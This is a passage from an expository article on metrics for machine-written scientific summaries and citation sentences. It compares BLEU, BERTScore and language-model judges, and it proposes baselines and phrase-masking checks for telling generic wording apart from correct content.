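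The choice between the two formulas matters for single sentences. Reference A yields "melatonin, sleep onset, adolescents" and Candidate 2 yields "melatonin, adolescents". The *ProtTeX* formula gives Candidate 2 a score of 2/3, but Bio-Entity BLEU with pairs gives it 0 because "melatonin" and "adolescents" aren't neighbors in the reference's list. Both formulas give Candidate 1 a score of 0. Computing BLEU on entities therefore removes the stock phrases but keeps BLEU's problem with single sentences.

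Neither formula represents what a sentence says about its entities. Wang and colleagues' PIO-Overlap had the same limit on medical conclusions, where it checked for the right treatments and outcomes but not the direction of effect. *MolSight* (2026), which presents a model that reads images of molecules, tests facts more directly with multiple-choice questions. Its main test of molecule descriptions has 5,786 questions, 3,113 of them about structure and the rest about a molecule's source, properties and applications. Generic phrasing earns no credit on such a test. But the questions measure whether a model can recognize a fact, and a model that can might still omit it from a description it writes.

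### Comparing meaning with BERTScore

BERTScore compares token vectors instead of using lists of terms. A language model turns each token of the candidate and the reference into a vector that depends on its context, and the metric calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token. Precision P is the average similarity between each candidate token and its closest match in the reference. Recall R is the average similarity between each reference token and its closest match in the candidate. *Structure-Enhanced Protein Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the usual final score as 2PR/(P + R).

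Partial similarity gives Candidate 2 some credit for "asleep", but it also gives Candidate 1 credit for naming the wrong things, because "adults" is close to "adolescents" and both "exercise" and "melatonin" are treatments. The identical stock words still match almost perfectly.

BERTScore has an option that replaces the plain averages with averages weighted by idf. A calculation with invented similarities shows what it can do. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, "adults" and "adolescents" 0.8, "asleep" and "sleep" 0.8, and every other closest match 0.6. With the same idf weights as before (4 for content terms, 1 for "study", "examined" and "effect", and 0 for function words), the recall is:

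| Recall against Reference A | Candidate 1 (false) | Candidate 2 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Weighted by idf | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Without the weights, the false sentence scores much higher than the true one. With them, the true sentence scores higher and gets credit for its paraphrase, which CIDEr could not give. But the false sentence still scores 0.71, because the cosine similarity between two English words in similar sentences is rarely near zero. The weights depend on the collection, as in CIDEr, so a paper that reports BERTScore should state whether it used them and where the frequencies came from.

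In practice, BERTScore gives different systems similar scores. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 short summaries of papers, mostly in biology and medicine, that researchers had written as notes in the reference lists of review articles. Five language models summarized the same papers from their abstracts. Because many papers had notes from several researchers, Lyu and Ke could also score one human summary against another.

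| Source of summary | Average words | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher | 25 | 0.045 | 0.273 | 0.216 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 0.029 | 0.263 | 0.222 | 0.882 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.019 | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.018 | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 0.005 | 0.227 | 0.213 | 0.870 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.013 | 0.223 | 0.226 | 0.859 |

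The BERTScores all lie between 0.859 and 0.882, although Qwen3's summaries averaged six times the length of the human ones. Scores this close together can still rank systems correctly, but readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.005 reflects anything they would notice.

Lyu and Ke take DeepSeek-R1's high METEOR score as a sign that it finds the same important information as experts. Length is at least as good an explanation, since METEOR puts most of its weight on recall and DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as many words as the researchers. The study has no expert ratings that could be used to distinguish between these explanations.

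BERTScore agreed with Takeshita and colleagues' annotators slightly less often than ROUGE-1 did. In *Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs*, however, it tracked the facts in related-work paragraphs somewhat better than ROUGE-L, though still weakly.

### Language models as judges

A language model can take the candidate, the reference and the paper as input and answer a question about them. It can recognize that "fall asleep sooner" describes sleep onset, and it could detect that Candidate 1 is about the wrong treatment. How well it does this depends heavily on the question.

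*Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* compares two ways of using a model to judge generated related-work sections. Ten researchers in language processing, all at postdoctoral level, read pairs of sections and chose the better one on three criteria. Self-Taught Evaluator, a model trained specifically as a judge, chose between the same sections as wholes. The paper's own framework, GREP, splits the task into small checks. For each citation, a judge model is given only the citing sentence, the opening parts of the cited paper, and examples of sentences that pass and fail, and it decides whether the paper supports the sentence. A program counts missing and invented citations without using a model.

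| Agreement with experts on | Self-Taught Evaluator | GREP, open models | GREP, proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether citations match the cited papers | 53% | 66% | 78% |
| How the section positions the new paper | 63% | 66% | 75% |
| How well revisions follow feedback | 47% | 66% | 69% |

Agreement by chance would be about 50%, so the specialized judge was close to useless on citations. Splitting up the task helped, but each figure is based on 30 expert judgments, with a margin of error of roughly 15 to 18 percentage points. The judge models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also outdated, and newer ones may do better.

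A separate test measured the judge models' accuracy on 50 citation sentences, about half of them attached to the wrong paper. GPT-4o got 82% right, Gemma 3 80%, Llama 3.3 72% and o3-mini 70%. Describing the wrong paper is the same kind of error as in Candidate 1, and it should be among the easiest to catch.

Checks of this kind favor vague sentences, because the judge decides whether the cited paper implies the sentence, and more papers imply a vague sentence than a specific one. "This work studies sleep" would pass for nearly any paper on melatonin. A system whose only feedback is GREP's citation check could raise its score by making vaguer claims, much as a system that maximizes overlap does by using stock phrases.

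*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on machine-written peer reviews, lists other biases in judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and certain styles. It also notes that verdicts change with the judge model and the wording of the prompt. Presenting each pair in both orders easily controls position bias. Style bias is harder to remove, and it could bring back the original problem, because Candidate 1 sounds more like a published sentence than Candidate 2. One method in the survey counts a result only if two different judge models agree, which reduces the effect of biases specific to one model but not of those they share.

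A rubric can direct a judge's attention to content. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) has its judge score a description's accuracy on the organism and on the protein's function separately, with partial credit for each. It does this because a description can closely follow the reference's wording and still name the wrong substrate, the molecule an enzyme acts on.

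### Checks that need no new metric

Researchers who keep BLEU or ROUGE for comparison with older work can still find out how much of a score comes from generic text.

The simplest check is to report the system's score next to that of a baseline that outputs the same sentence for every input. That sentence should be the one from the training data that scores best on a separate validation set. Caglayan and colleagues instead searched for theirs using the test references.

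Human sentences about other papers make a second baseline. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) calibrated BLEU for code comments by comparing the comments on pairs of functions from different projects, from the same project and from the same part of a program. Applied to scientific text, the method would score each reference against published sentences about a random paper, a paper in the same field and a paper on the same topic. Those scores would show how much BLEU a system can gain from fluent writing, the conventions of a field and the right topic without saying anything true about the paper. If a new system scores only slightly above the same-field baseline, its BLEU score is little evidence about the quality of its content.

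Researchers can test whether a ranking depends on matches in stock phrases by replacing those phrases with a placeholder that never matches, leaving it out of the totals, and reporting the result next to the ordinary score. A placeholder is better than deletion, which joins the words on either side and creates new n-grams. The list of phrases should come from the training references, for example every sequence of three or more words that appears in at least 1% of them.

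If the list contains "the study examined the effect of", six words of Reference A remain. Candidate 1 matches "on" and "in", so its ROUGE-1 drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Candidate 2 matches "melatonin" and "adolescents", so its score rises from 0.17 to 0.33. Masking function words as well leaves four words. Candidate 1 matches none of them, and Candidate 2 matches two.

The openings of summaries are a good place to look for phrases to mask. Lyu and Ke found that the words summaries add to the source abstract appear mostly at the beginning of the summary, and that most of them are framing words such as "study", "demonstrates" and "shows". A person should check the list of phrases to mask, since one like "there is insufficient evidence to" states a finding. For the same reason, the masked score should accompany the ordinary one, not replace it. If two systems swap ranks when the stock phrases are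 masked, the original ranking depended on those phrases.

**Ask about specificity and correctness separately.** A single quality score mixes two different faults. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025), a language model rates descriptions of molecules from 1 to 10, and the instructions for a score of 2 or 3 cover both vague, generic text and text that refers to the wrong type of compound. A low average therefore can't tell a developer whether the system says too little or says things that are false. Two yes-or-no questions can:

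| Sentence about the melatonin paper | Could it describe only a few papers? | Does the paper support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The study examined the effect of exercise on blood pressure in adults" | Yes | No |
| "This study extends earlier work on sleep" | No | Yes |
| "Here we test whether taking melatonin helps adolescents to fall asleep sooner" | Yes | Yes |

Luu and colleagues' judges answered both questions, which is how the study could show that its retrieval system's sentences were specific but often wrong.

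Both human and machine judges need to be tested before anyone relies on their answers. The easiest test, which Luu and colleagues used, is to mix published sentences attached to the wrong papers into the set being judged. Judges who can consult the full paper should reject far more of these sentences than Luu and colleagues' judges, who had only abstracts. The more of them the judges still accept, the less their other answers can be trusted.
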